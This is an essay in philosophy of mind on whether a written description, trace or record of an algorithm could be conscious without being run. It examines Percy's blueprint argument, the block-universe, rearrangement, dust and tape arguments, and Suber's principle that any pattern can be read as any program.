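# Could an algorithm be conscious when it is written down but not run? Static descriptions and the arbitrariness of encoding

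## An algorithm written down and an algorithm run

The computational theory of consciousness is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for conscious experience, whether it is done by neurons, silicon or brass cogs. Discussions of the theory usually assume that the computation must run. Yet a book or a disk could hold a complete specification of the algorithm without any machine ever running it. If the algorithm matters for experience and the material does not, we can ask what running it adds, and whether the book or the disk might already be enough.

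The main objection to the view that a written algorithm could be conscious is that the same marks can specify different algorithms to readers who use different notations. A reader free to invent notations could perhaps take almost any pattern, even cracks in a pavement, for almost any algorithm. A theory on which written algorithms are conscious therefore seems to imply that pavements are conscious too. Assessing this objection requires distinguishing five things that people ordinarily conflate when they talk about "programs": the rule, the text that sets it out, the machine that follows it, the machine's activity on one occasion, and the record of that activity.

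### Consciousness and computation

A system is conscious in the sense used here, called phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. This is easy to confuse with intelligence, but we can establish that a chess program finds good moves without settling whether it feels anything. So a computational theory of thinking could be true even if a computational theory of experience were false, and only the theory of experience is at issue here.

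*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in the literature to conflating the computational theory with functionalism, the wider view that what makes a state mental is its pattern of causes and effects within a system. The computational theory adds that these causal roles reduce to computational roles, which a functionalist need not accept. The paper also describes the computational theory as probably the dominant view among computer scientists. Its popularity among philosophers is less clear. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, notes that functionalism was the most popular account of consciousness in a 2020 survey of philosophers, but the survey did not offer computationalism as an answer.

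Computational functionalism is usually defined in terms of running a computation. The Co-Sentience Initiative, a research project that Percy leads, defines it as the view that performing computations of the right kind is necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. Only the sufficiency claim matters for written algorithms. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* equates the activity of the mind with the execution of a program. Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, defines such theories as those that link consciousness to the execution of computations, and adds that execution by hand or on the cogs of Babbage's Analytical Engine would count as much as execution on a chip. These definitions stipulate that the computation is run, so they cannot show that running it matters.

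### One device, written, built, run and logged

A device small enough to write out in full makes the remaining terms easier to hold on to. Percy uses one with two inputs and two outputs, each of which is either 0 or 1:

| Inputs (A, then B) | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Output A is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, a function called XOR. Output B is 1 only when both inputs are 1, a function called AND. Together they add two one-digit binary numbers, with B as the carry and A as the digit to its right. For example, 1 plus 1 makes B 1 and A 0, giving "10", which is two in binary.

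An *algorithm* is a finite rule that specifies, step by step, how states and inputs turn into further states and outputs. The adder's algorithm, which finishes in one step and has no memory, is among the simplest, and nobody proposes it as a candidate for experience. The rule itself has no weight or location, and an engineer can implement it in transistors, relays or water valves. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) uses the term "implementational ambiguity" for the fact that many different physical systems can implement the same computation.

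A *description*, or blueprint, is a physical pattern that specifies an algorithm to whoever or whatever reads it in the right language. Copying out the two outputs of each row of the table, from top to bottom, gives 00101001, and those eight digits on a sheet of paper describe the adder. A coffee stain can ruin the text without changing the rule, though people often confuse the two. The same distinction applies to stored software. In *The Existence of Software*, Steinhart rejects the common idea that software is abstract, because a document on a hard drive has a location and consists of real mass-energy.

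The digits describe the adder because of a convention. The inputs count upward from 00 to 11, each row contributes two digits, and output A comes before output B. This convention is a *language*, a rule that assigns algorithms to physical patterns, and it isn't in the ink. Another engineer might write tables column by column, with all four values of output A before those of output B. She would read 00101001 as 0010 followed by 1001. For her, output A is 1 only when the first input is larger (1 and 0), and output B is 1 only when the inputs are equal, so the device compares two digits. The same string therefore describes an adder in the row language and a comparator in the column language, and both languages are sensible.

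In an example from Gamez, 24 bits in a computer's memory spell "red" if one reads them in groups of eight as ASCII, and "ruin" if one reads them in groups of six using a different numbering of the letters.

The word "description" has a second meaning in this literature, which can be confusing. Hilary Putnam's 1967 statement of the computational view, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes at length, equates the capacity for pain with possessing a "Description" of a certain kind. Putnam's "Description" is a machine table that is true of an organism, in the sense that the organism's own states follow one another as the table specifies. A sheet with 00101001 written on it contains a table, but the sheet's own states don't follow that table, so the claim that the sheet could be conscious goes beyond Putnam's statement.

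To build the adder, an engineer wires both inputs to an XOR gate and to an AND gate. The resulting circuit *implements* the algorithm, meaning that it really computes it. Chalmers (2012) gives the most influential account of this relation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. He holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, he requires a mapping *f* from the system's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton. For every transition rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), if the system were in any physical state that *f* maps to S and received any physical input that *f* maps to I, this would reliably cause it to enter a state that *f* maps to S′ and produce an output that *f* maps to O′.

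The adder has only one internal state, so the conditionals can leave it out. There are four of them, one for each row of the table. A high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. The circuit implements the adder if each row's inputs would reliably cause that row's outputs. For example, two low inputs would cause two low outputs, and two high inputs would cause a high output A and a high output B. All four conditionals have to hold, including those for inputs the circuit never receives.

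A mapping in this sense differs from a language, though both are ways of reading something. The mapping pairs the states of a working system with the states of an automaton, and the system's causal behaviour then either satisfies the conditionals or fails to. A language pairs a static pattern with a whole algorithm, and the pattern need not do anything. Ma and Kanai (2026) use a transistor to illustrate the contrast in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. The label "1" is conventional, and engineers decide how much voltage counts as high. But once they have decided, the device alone determines whether that voltage opens a gate or drives the next transistor.

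*Execution*, or a run, is a physical process in which each state brings about the next as the algorithm requires. For example, someone sets both inputs high, the gates respond, and a moment later output A is low and output B is high. Implementation is a lasting relation between the circuit and all four rows of the table, whereas this run is an event that took the circuit through one of them. Steinhart defines running a program in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. He counts a process as running a program if it begins in one of the program's states and the program's transitions generate everything after that. A process must contain more than one event, so, as he points out, the last event in a process does not run the program. By the same definition, neither does a single configuration that never leads to another.

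An algorithm can also be run on paper. Vasco's *The Pen & Paper Argument* reproduces an objection to the computational theory in which someone works through a supposedly conscious program by hand, doing each matrix multiplication in turn for as many years as it takes. This is execution, because reading each line causes the person to write the next. For the adder, the equivalent step is looking up 1 and 1 in the table and writing down 01, which doesn't happen when the sheet with 00101001 on it is left untouched.

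A *trace* is the list of states that one particular run passes through. If the circuit's log gives the inputs and then the outputs, the run with both inputs high is recorded as 1101. This looks much like the description, which is also a short row of digits, but it specifies less about the device. Each of the 256 eight-digit strings in the row language describes a different device, while the entry 1101 is compatible with 64 of those devices, including a broken one whose outputs are stuck at 0 and 1 whatever the inputs. Logging all four cases of the adder would be enough to recover its table. For an algorithm even roughly as complex as a brain, no feasible log would come close to covering the cases.

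A logged trace of a run is also different from the run itself. Ma and Kanai distinguish a system whose mechanisms make a systematic difference to its later states from one that merely passes through a sequence of states that somebody can match to a computation afterwards. The log entry does neither, because it is static text, like the algorithm's description.

### Percy's blueprint argument

*Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a 27-page draft by Chris Percy dated February 2024, gives a short version of the argument that a written description of an algorithm cannot be enough for consciousness, or cannot be enough without unacceptable consequences. Percy directs the Co-Sentience Initiative and studies artificial consciousness, according to *Chris Percy*, PRISM's page for a podcast interview. The draft seems never to have been published in a journal. PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers,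 lists it as a manuscript and shows no other version.

Most of the draft is about algorithms that do run and three choices that physics seems to leave open even then: where a system ends, which of its features count as inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. Percy therefore begins by assuming execution. He writes that algorithms have to run in a physical substrate to have any causal effect, and that one that exists as a concept or a blueprint is "a description only". He understands causation counterfactually, meaning that a different input would reliably have led to the appropriately different output. He states this as an assumption and does not defend it in the body of the paper.

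In the appendix, Percy drops the assumption to see whether the computational theory would fare better without it. There are two ways to drop it, which match the difference between a rule and a text. The first is that consciousness might need only the bare concept of the algorithm, with no physical embodiment. Percy replies that such concepts are either everywhere, in which case everything is conscious, or nowhere, in which case humans are not. The second is that a physical description of the algorithm might be enough. Percy answers this in two sentences, which the next paragraph spells out.

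1. A physical description of the right algorithm suffices for phenomenal consciousness, whether or not anything ever executes it.
2. A physical pattern describes an algorithm only in some language.
3. There are infinitely many languages, and nothing physical privileges one of them as the right one.
4. So any sufficiently information-dense structure describes every algorithm, the right one included.
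5. So any such structure is conscious, and the theory no longer separates conscious things from others.

Percy does not believe step 1 but supposes it to see where it leads. Step 2 generalizes the point about the row and column conventions. For step 3, Percy says explicitly in the appendix that there are infinitely many languages, but only implies that nothing privileges one of them. He argues for a similar claim in the body of the paper, where he finds no innate way to prefer one assignment of meanings to a machine's outputs over another.

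Similar claims about working machines are common. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* uses the term "interpretational ambiguity" for cases where several computational descriptions fit one physical system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) claims that any computational description depends on a choice of states, inputs and outputs that the physical facts do not determine. Step 3 applies the same idea to texts.

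Step 4 depends on taking "describes" to mean "describes in some language or other". If no language is privileged, the word can have no other sense. Percy does not define "sufficiently information-dense", but the natural reading is that the structure needs at least as many distinguishable parts as the description has places. The adder's description has eight places with two options each, so a row of eight pebbles, some dark and some pale, would be enough. A description of a mind would need vastly more. Percy says the human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections, and that a pail of water has about 10^27 atoms, so everyday objects do not obviously lack enough parts.

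John Searle suggested in 1990 that some assignment of 0s and 1s to the molecules of a wall would match the workings of a word processor. Philosophers answered by tightening the definition of computation, so that a system computes only if it has the right causal or counterfactual structure. Percy accepts that this resolves most of the problem with such cases, but says that the difficulty about meanings is "returned in full" once descriptions suffice. A theory that starts from step 1 cannot use the philosophers' answer, because it requires no causal structure. If a theory still requires execution, the two readings of 00101001 are not a problem for it, because it never attributed consciousness to strings.

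### What the conclusion would cost

Step 5 is not a contradiction, so a determined theorist could accept it. To show what the theorist would give up, Percy lists three things people want from a computational theory of consciousness.

One is *causal relevance*. Algorithms turn inputs into outputs, so a theory that ties experience to them could connect experience with what a creature does next. This appeals to anyone who hopes to explain why evolution might have favoured conscious animals. Another is *substrate neutrality*, which means that any material will do if it can support the required causal structure. The range of materials is wide, since a universal computer can be built from parts as simple as NAND gates. This attracts people who hope to upload their minds or who suspect that restricting consciousness to biology is mere chauvinism. Percy calls the last *assignment discrimination*.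 The theory should pick out a modest subset of physical things as conscious, for the clear reason that only they execute the relevant algorithm. It should count animals and perhaps some machines as conscious, but not rivers, cells, cities or solar systems.

Step 5 removes the last of these. Percy calls the result near-panpsychism, which he defines as a great many extra conscious entities for each one that a theorist meant to include. The blueprint version is an extreme case because, by step 4, each dense structure has every algorithm at once. If different algorithms come with different experiences, the same pail of water has all of those experiences.

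This problem also affects research. Gamez describes how one might test a computational theory by finding the computations that a conscious brain executes and an unconscious brain does not. If descriptions are enough for consciousness and any dense structure describes everything, researchers would find no difference, because anaesthetised and dead brains are as dense as waking ones.

Ruling out odd materials such as pebbles and water would reduce the number of candidates, but it would conflict with substrate neutrality, the idea that materials do not matter, which was part of the theory's appeal. In Percy's view, choosing a reader whose language counts as the correct one does not help either, because the theory set out to explain the reader's own point of view.

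Percy does not find near-panpsychism absurd. He ends the paper by wondering whether losing assignment discrimination would be so harmful, and he recommends that computationalists accept a pluralism of very many minds, provided that causal relevance and substrate neutrality survive. But he assumes at the start that an unexecuted algorithm has no causal effect, so someone who thinks such an algorithm could be conscious cannot meet the condition of causal relevance.

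## Arguments that a description or record could be conscious

Percy gives no reason to believe that a physical description of the right algorithm is enough for consciousness. But a physicist, a roboticist, a philosopher and a novelist have each come close to the idea, from premises that many computationalists accept. One argument starts from the physics of time. Another involves slowing a running computation, pausing it and scattering its parts. A third is that a computation matters only for its output, which a tape can hold.

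These arguments concern different static objects, and a reply that defeats one argument may leave another standing. It helps to separate the objects first.

### Program text, full trace and abstract structure

A counter can hold a two-digit binary number and move to the next number at each tick of a clock, going from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. It can also have a hold switch that keeps the number the same while the switch is on.

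An engineer can describe the counter by listing the state that follows each of its four states, first with the switch off and then with it on: 01 10 11 00, 00 01 10 11. These 16 digits on a card are a *program text*. A log of five successive states with the switch off, such as 00 01 10 11 00, is a *full trace* because it gives the machine's complete state at every tick. The *abstract structure* is the pattern of four states and eight transitions, considered apart from any card, log or machine, and if abstract structures exist at all, they exist whether or not anyone writes them down.

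| Object | The counter's version | Physical? | Covers cases that did not occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program text | 16 digits on a card | Yes | Yes, in the right language |
| Full trace | 10 digits in a log | Yes | No |
| Abstract structure | Four states, eight transitions | No | Yes |

Only the log records anything that happened.

### The argument from timelessness

Many physicists and philosophers think that past, present and future are equally real. This view, known as the block universe, suggests the following argument.

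1. Past, present and future are equally real, so a person's conscious life is a fixed pattern in four-dimensional spacetime.
2. On the computational theory, experience depends on the structure of that pattern, whatever its material.
3. A stored record can have the same structure.
4. So the stored record has the same experience.

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, comes close to the view that a description could be conscious when he asks what a computer would have to do to simulate our universe. He notes that the computer's speed has no effect on how fast time seems to pass for the inhabitants, and that general relativity offers no natural global time to match to the computer's steps. He finds it more natural to picture the universe from outside, as a spacetime that does not unfold. The computer could therefore store all the four-dimensional data and compute nothing, and the simulated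 world should "still feel as real to its inhabitants".

Tegmark adds that the storage format should not matter, even if it involves compression. The laws of physics compress a history very well, because an initial state and some equations are enough to generate the rest. He concludes that the complete description would probably fit on a memory stick. But compression turns a full trace into a program text. The uncompressed data contain an entry for every moment of a person's life, while the compressed data contain only the initial state and the equations, with no entry for any person until somebody works out the consequences. Someone could therefore accept that the full trace contains experience and still deny that the compressed version does.

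However, even the uncompressed record lacks the right structure. The laws of nature still hold in a block universe, so a brain's state depends on its state the moment before, in that a different earlier state would generally have led to a different later one. Entries in a record do not depend on each other in this way. Forcing the running counter from 01 to 11 makes its next state 00 instead of 10, but changing 01 to 11 in the log leaves the next entry at 10.

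The memory stick is also part of the block universe and has its own four-dimensional pattern. That pattern consists of electric charges that stay in place for years, whereas the brain's pattern is full of neurons that set off other neurons. The two match only if we treat positions along the stick as moments in a life. So even someone who thinks that time does not flow can say that the brain's pattern, unlike the stick's, varies along the time dimension.

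In *The Tao of It and Bit*, Stoica (2013) objects to Tegmark on grounds closer to Percy's. He attributes to Tegmark the view that a universe exists if someone has its description on a CD-ROM. Stoica replies that if we can choose any language, even the string "0" would specify every possible universe. He adds that the language would itself need to be specified in another language, and that one in a third, and so on in a regress.

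In the 2007 paper, though, Tegmark thinks it would be absurd if the existence of a memory stick affected whether the world it describes is real. He holds that our physical reality is a mathematical structure, and that all other mathematical structures are equally real. Any structure that contains self-aware beings therefore has inhabitants who find themselves in a physical world, whether or not anybody stores a description of it. Stoica's objection does not apply to this view, because an abstract structure needs no language. But the view does not support the claim that a memory stick could be conscious either. A drawback of the view is that it implies a huge number of minds. Tegmark denies that everything imaginable exists, since much of it has no exact mathematical definition, but every mind that does have one would be real.

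### Moravec's books and clocks

Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, reaches a similar position. He argues that a simulated person could live in a program that runs slowly, intermittently or backwards, with its numbers in binary or Roman numerals. People outside need a viewing program to turn the machine's states into pictures, and Moravec sees no obvious limit to how elaborate this translation can be. At the extreme, an ordinary clock simulates a whole world, given a book that lists what happens in that world at each tick. The clock is then unnecessary, because anyone can read the book at their own pace.

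Moravec concludes that the relationships that make up a mind exist in their own right, as Plato thought numbers do. In his view, a brain, a robot or a book is "just a way of peeking at them", and the mind was never in the machine or the book. Like Tegmark, he locates experience in the abstract structure.

He also considers the objection that we can interact with a running simulation but not with a script. He replies that some scripts do allow interaction. For example, in old programmed-learning textbooks, students turned to page 56 if they answered A and to page 79 if they answered B. He claims that any interactive mechanism, including a human being, is mathematically a compact version of a script that contains a response to every possible history of inputs.

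Such a script is better than a trace because it covers cases that never occur. It is also enormous, since a script for a conversation with 100 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2^100, or about 10^30, sequences of answers. The script specifies what would follow from each answer, but its pages do not cause one another, and nothing happens in the textbook until a student turns to page 56.

Moravec accepts disturbing moral consequences. If simulations only let us see minds that exist anyway, the builders of a simulation full of people in agony are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters. In his view, cruelty to people in the street is worse because its effects on our own future are harder to undo. He is consistent, but anyone who thinks running the simulation adds suffering to the world has to reject his view of books.

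In a short sequel, *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) offers a different argument. He imagines a conscious AI that lives in a virtual world inside one computer. The only person who knows about it dies, and the box that translates its states into speech is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running. Years later somebody builds a new box from his notes, and the AI tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec infers that the AI was interpreting itself all along. He says that once we accept interpretations that nobody outside knows about, we have to accept every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

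That last inference goes too far. The example suggests that a mind can exist without being observed, but it gives no reason to think that a mind can exist without being run. We have reason to believe in the AI's unobserved life because the computer was running, and what happened during those years caused the story the AI later tells. If somebody had switched the computer off and kept its memory intact, the AI would have had nothing to tell about those years.

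### The argument from rearrangement

This argument begins with a run and changes it a little at a time.

1. A system that runs the right computation has an experience.
2. Slowing or pausing the run does not change the experience, because the system passes through the same states.
3. Moving the states apart in space and time does not change it either, because each state is still the same.
4. With enough rearrangement, nothing remains except a collection of states with no causal links between them.
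5. So a collection of states is enough, and a full trace is such a collection.

In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), each step leads easily to the next. A disease is destroying all of a young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to give it the patterns of firing that go with pleasant experiences. When a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists plan to join the halves with wires. But wires or radio would delay impulses between the halves while everything else kept its normal pace. So one scientist proposes giving each half a programmed cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other. Since no signals have to pass between them, the halves can go to different laboratories, which eventually run them on different days.

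A worried colleague called Cassander points out that the others are abandoning first the proximity of the two halves, then the causal connection between them, and then their synchronization. Each time, the others reply that neither half could detect the difference. Nothing in the neurons registers where an impulse came from, and if the scientists attached a mouth, the young man would report the same pleasures.

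Ten centuries later every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. One attendant, Spoilar, realizes that by the same reasoning a single neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every experience that neurons can produce. Such neurons are already firing in everyone's head, so the project is pointless. Worse, if so little physical activity is enough for every possible experience, then nobody's experience is good evidence about the physical world, and this undermines the evidence for brains and neurons that started the project. The story is a reductio, which suggests that we need to keep some of Cassander's conditions, but Zuboff leaves open which.

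A computationalist can give a more specific reply, accepting the earlier steps but rejecting Bert's cartridges. In Chalmers's account of implementation, the parts of a system must be disposed to respond to one another, even in circumstances that never arise. Wires and radio preserve these dispositions. The delay is no obstacle in principle, because the scientists could slow the rest of the brain by the same factor. The cartridges remove the dispositions, because each half would receive the same impulses whatever the other half did.

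The counter has the same weak point. Its left digit changes only when the right digit goes from 1 to 0. An engineer could cut the connection between the digits and fit a timer that changes the left digit at every second tick. The two devices go through exactly the same states while the hold switch is off. When it is on, the original stops, but the altered device's left digit keeps changing because the timer plays back part of a count that the original computes.

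The same things happen inside the left digit whether a timer or the digit next to it is driving it. But whether the device is counting depends on how its parts are related, and those relations can change without changing what happens inside any one part. Asking how either half of the brain would know means assuming that experience depends only on what happens inside each part. Someone who thinks that experience belongs to the brain as a whole has no reason to accept that assumption.

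A theory that stops here may have to deny that the young man has the same experience with good cartridges, even though his neurons fire exactly as before and an attached mouth would say the same things. Marchal's filmed graph and Maudlin's Olympia, two thought experiments about playback and idle machinery, are built around this difficulty.

One might also object that causal history cannot matter so much, because a brain that formed by accident and lasted for one second could surely have a second of experience. A computationalist can agree, because while that brain lasted, its neurons would be disposed to respond to one another in all the usual ways, which is not true of a set of scattered brain states.

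If someone stops a simulation of a person overnight and resumes it in the morning, the simulated person notices no gap. This shows that the pause doesn't change the person's experience, but not that the person has any experience while the computer is off. Only that further claim would support the idea that a stored state is conscious.

### Egan's dust

In *The Dust Theory*, Egan answers readers' questions about his 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which Paul Durham runs a simulated Copy of himself and computes its states out of order. The Copy notices nothing. If order and location make no difference, the states do not have to come from a computer. They might already be scattered across the universe like dust, and any arrangement of dust that includes an observer's successive states would be enough for that observer to exist. Egan says Moravec's essay covers essentially the same ideas.

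He agrees that Durham's experiments in the story prove nothing, since the initial state determines the Copy's final state, including its memories, however the computer runs the computation. The mouth's report in Zuboff's story also proves nothing, because it would be the same whether or not anyone had felt anything.

Egan also admits that a computer almost certainly could not find the Copy's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. A more realistic Durham would first compute all of them in some other encoding, then reproduce them in the scrambled order. The scrambled sequence would then be a copy of an ordinary run, and any experience might belong to the ordinary run. Dust that falls into place by chance does not require an earlier run, but appealing to it gives up the series of small changes that made the argument persuasive.

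Readers have objected to Egan that conscious states need a real causal relationship. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Philosophers since Hume have defended similar views, but these do not obviously support the dust theory. Striking a match correlates with a flame across many matches that nobody selected to produce that correlation. To find Durham in the dust, we have to select grains because they form the sequence we want, so the correlation comes from our selection.

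Egan says he takes the theory "not very seriously", though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His own objection is empirical. If every arrangement containing an observer were real, those with chaotic surroundings would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one. We see simple, uniform laws everywhere, so the pure theory is probably false.

This objection assumes that each arrangement counts equally. Moravec instead assumes that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that could contain us, because fewer things have to be just right. Nobody has shown how the arrangements should be counted. Tegmark calls this the measure problem and says that physicists had not solved it even for much more limited collections of universes. Egan's evidence is therefore good only if something like his way of counting is correct.

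In *getting over dust theory*, an online discussion, one contributor sets the theory aside because nobody can interact with an observer whose states are scattered through spacetime. This may be a good reason not to worry about such observers, but it leaves open whether they exist.

### The argument from output

*The conscious tape*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, starts from the philosopher William Rapaport's distinction between saying that cognition is computable and saying that it is computation. The first claim requires only that some algorithm produce the right results. Applied to consciousness, it seems to lead to the following argument.

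1. Consciousness is something that the right computation produces, so the output matters and the choice of algorithm and machine does not.
2. Any output, even one that a machine produces gradually, has a static representation with the same information.
3. For a computationalist, outputs with the same information are equivalent.
4. So if a machine computes consciousness and writes the result on a tape, the tape is conscious.

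The post presents a dilemma rather than a strict reductio, and the author does not endorse the conclusion. The alternative is that consciousness is the computing itself. The author thinks a computationalist cannot say this, because in a computational analysis an algorithm never has an extra effect that another algorithm with the same output lacks. The author admits to being stuck, and complains that readers who pick the alternative have not dealt with its problems. The post ends by suggesting that a conscious device might observe itself and supply its own meanings, which "a static representation clearly can't".

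The alternative is stronger than the author allows. Computer scientists often distinguish between algorithms that produce the same output. For example, two programs can sort the same list by making different comparisons and passing through different intermediate states. Chalmers's definition of implementation includes internal states and the transitions between them, as well as outputs. A theory that ties experience to those transitions is still computational, and it gives no reason to think that the result on the tape is conscious.

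The author also asks whether turning a running process into a static record is a bigger change than replacing neurons with Tinkertoys. It clearly is in one respect, because a good Tinkertoy brain would respond to different inputs just as the original would, while the tape doesn't respond to any input.

One commenter accepts that a tape could be conscious if it records enough. A tape with only the final result, such as a move by the chess computer Deep Blue, seems to contain too little. But a second machine could write out the entire history of the first machine's computation, and the commenter is comfortable calling that tape conscious. Another replies that a complete debugging trace is still not the program, though a machine that replayed the tape would reproduce the original consciousness. The first commenter answers that tracing a thought through the tape takes the same interpretive work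 as tracing it through the machine, so the two are mathematically equivalent. Their sequences of states may be equivalent, but the tape and the machine still differ because the trace leaves out what the machine would have done under other conditions.

Another comment takes the idea of compression further. If a machine has no inputs, its initial state and N fix its state after N steps, so perhaps we could run the machine just by adding one to N. A second commenter compares this to starting a stopwatch beside a comatose patient and declaring the patient well. The initial state and N do specify a later state, but anyone who wants to know that state must still do the computation.

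### Einstein's brain in a book

*The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology that contains Zuboff's story, also includes Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain". The Tortoise tells Achilles about a book that records Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Each page has numbers that specify how much stimulation makes one neuron fire, which other neurons it affects, and how the numbers should change after it fires. To talk to Einstein, a reader works out which auditory neurons a spoken question would trigger, follows the effects from page to page, and works out what the neurons that control the mouth would make Einstein say.

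At one page for each of Percy's 10^11 neurons, a reader who looked at one page a second would need more than 3,000 years to go through the book once. Hofstadter asks who is giving the answers if they sound like Einstein, and what the reader has contributed. Neither question depends on how fast the reader works.

The reader doesn't need to know physics or German. If we replace Einstein's book with one about somebody else, the same reader following the same procedure produces that person's answers instead. So nearly everything specific to Einstein is in the book, which also covers questions nobody ever asked him. This makes the book a much better candidate for consciousness than a tape of a few of his remarks.

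The reader makes one page affect another. A number on one page leads her to change a number on the next, and her changes affect the answers to later questions. While she does this, she and the book together run the algorithm, as in execution by pen and paper. When she closes the book, the numbers remain but no longer affect one another. Similarly, a disk can hold everything distinctive about how a chess program plays, and the processor could run any other program just as well, but the disk does not make moves by itself.

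### Capacity and exercise, having and specifying

A written program has some properties even if no one runs it. If a card has Euclid's algorithm on it, a mathematician can prove, without ever using the algorithm, that it finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. But the proof is about what a run would produce. To get from the card to the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, which is 21, someone has to do the divisions.

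"This algorithm is conscious" is ambiguous in a similar way. It may mean that any system running the algorithm would be conscious, as the computational theory claims. That can be true even if nobody ever runs the algorithm. Or it may mean that the algorithm on the card is conscious now, which confuses having a capacity with exercising it. The card doesn't even have the capacity. An adder circuit without power can be said to have the capacity to add, because its gates would respond as soon as someone supplied current. A sheet with the adder's table on it would not respond to current, so someone would have to build the circuit or do the adding by hand.

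The other distinction is between having a property and specifying it. Antognini, in a blog post against the computational theory, observes that a simulation of the weather does not produce rain. He means this as an objection to consciousness in running computations too. A computationalist can reply that simulating some activities also performs them. A computer that simulates a person doing sums does the sums, and consciousness may be more like arithmetic than like rain. This reply does not extend to descriptions, because a page that specifies a calculation has not calculated anything.

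A defender of conscious descriptions could compare consciousness to a mathematical property. The number 17 is prime whether or not anyone tests it. If certain algorithms are conscious in the same way, nobody has to run them. Tegmark and Moravec believe roughly this. But on this view, nobody has to write the algorithms down either.

A mathematical proof would be a better model for a conscious description, since a written proof is still a proof when nobody is reading it. But marks on paper are a proof only in a particular language, and the same marks might be a mistake or nonsense in a different notation. If consciousness worked like this, the same sheet of paper could be conscious in one engineer's notation and not in another's, just as 00101001 describes an adder in one and a comparator in the other.

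## How any pattern can be read as any algorithm

The row and column conventions give 00101001 two readings, but in step 4 of the argument, Percy claims that a structure with enough parts describes every algorithm, including whichever one is supposed to suffice for consciousness. Part of this claim is a theorem with a short proof, and the rest depends on what we count as a language.

### Suber's Noiseless Principle

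A similar claim came up decades before Percy's draft, when Suber (1988) tried to define software. *What is Software?* begins with the proposal that software is simply pattern, and Suber then looks for a way to exclude noise. A disk whose cells are magnetized at random has a pattern, but few people would call it a program.

Suber argues that we cannot rule out that random bits are a program. A clever person could work backwards from the bits, inventing a programming language and a machine for which they are a meaningful program. He calls this the Noiseless Principle: "no pattern is noise to all possible machines and languages". He asserts it only for finite patterns, and he excludes the trivial reading in which the bits are a program that does the same thing whatever its input. He supports the principle partly by analogy with the fact that we can find some order in any set of data points,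 and he admits that he has not proved it.

Suber argues that requiring software to be executable does not rule out random bits. "Executable" cannot mean "running", since a word processor on a disk in a drawer is still software, so it has to mean that the program could run. But a program may be unable to run today because nobody has compiled it, because it is full of bugs, because no machine has enough memory, or because nobody has invented the language in which it makes sense. Suber thinks these cases differ only in degree, and that random bits are further along the same scale.

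Suber puts more weight on the point that noise does execute. If we load random bits as a program, the machine will probably crash, but the bits will have caused the crash. Some badly written programs can be exited only by crashing. We seem to need the programmer's purpose to tell good executions from bad ones. Suber is reluctant to build purpose into the definition of software, because he wants to leave open whether the patterns in a brain, which nobody programmed, are software.

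The point about crashes shows only that having some effect on a machine is too easy a test. We could ask instead whether the bits make a particular machine do something specific, such as add two numbers. Random bits would nearly always fail this test if we chose the machine beforehand. The Noiseless Principle still holds because Suber lets us change the machine, the language or both after seeing the bits.

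Suber concludes that everything with a definite pattern is software, including the trees in the Yukon, a dirty ashtray and the commas in the first edition of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. But he denies that ashtrays are undeciphered texts. Somebody could read and execute the ashtray as a program, but only with a suitable language and machine, and what the program did would depend on which ones they chose. His conclusion is therefore about what people could do with an ashtray, while step 4 is about what the ashtray already describes. The two claims are equivalent only if "describes" has the loose sense that step 4 relies on.

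### One string, 256 algorithms

For texts of a fixed length, a simple procedure can replace Suber's clever person. Suppose eight coin tosses give the string 11010010. We can adopt a language in which we flip every digit except the sixth, then read the result as a table in the row language. The string becomes 00101001, so in this language it describes the adder.

We can write the flipping instructions as a second string, called a key, with 1 for "flip" and 0 for "leave alone". The key for the adder is 11111011. Applying a key amounts to combining the two strings with XOR, one pair of digits at a time. Other keys turn the same string into other devices:

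| Key | 11010010 becomes | Device in the row language |
|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | 11010010 | Output A is 1 when the inputs are equal, output B is 1 when the first input is 0 |
| 11111011 | 00101001 | The adder |
| 10011011 | 01001001 | The comparator |
| 10000111 | 01010101 | A broken device with its outputs stuck at 0 and 1 |

We find the key for any target by writing 1 wherever the string and the target differ and 0 wherever they agree. For a given string, the 256 keys match the 256 tables with two inputs and two outputs one to one, so any string of eight binary digits, including 11010010, can be read as any of those tables.

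The proof works for any length, not just eight, because the key *s* XOR *t* turns any pattern *s* into any text *t* of the same length. The 16 digits that describe the counter need a 16-digit key, and the text of a large program needs a very long one. If the pattern is longer than the text, the language can include a rule to ignore the spare digits.

Such a language is more than a disguised name for the adder, because with the key 11111011, the 256 possible strings still describe 256 different devices. An engineer could use this language for all her two-input designs.

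The construction only works if the language can treat some digits differently from others. Suppose a language can only rearrange the digits, as changing from rows to columns does, or swap 0 and 1 throughout. Since 11010010 has four 1s and four 0s, every string we can make from it also has four of each. There are 70 such strings, but the adder's table isn't one of them because it has only three 1s.

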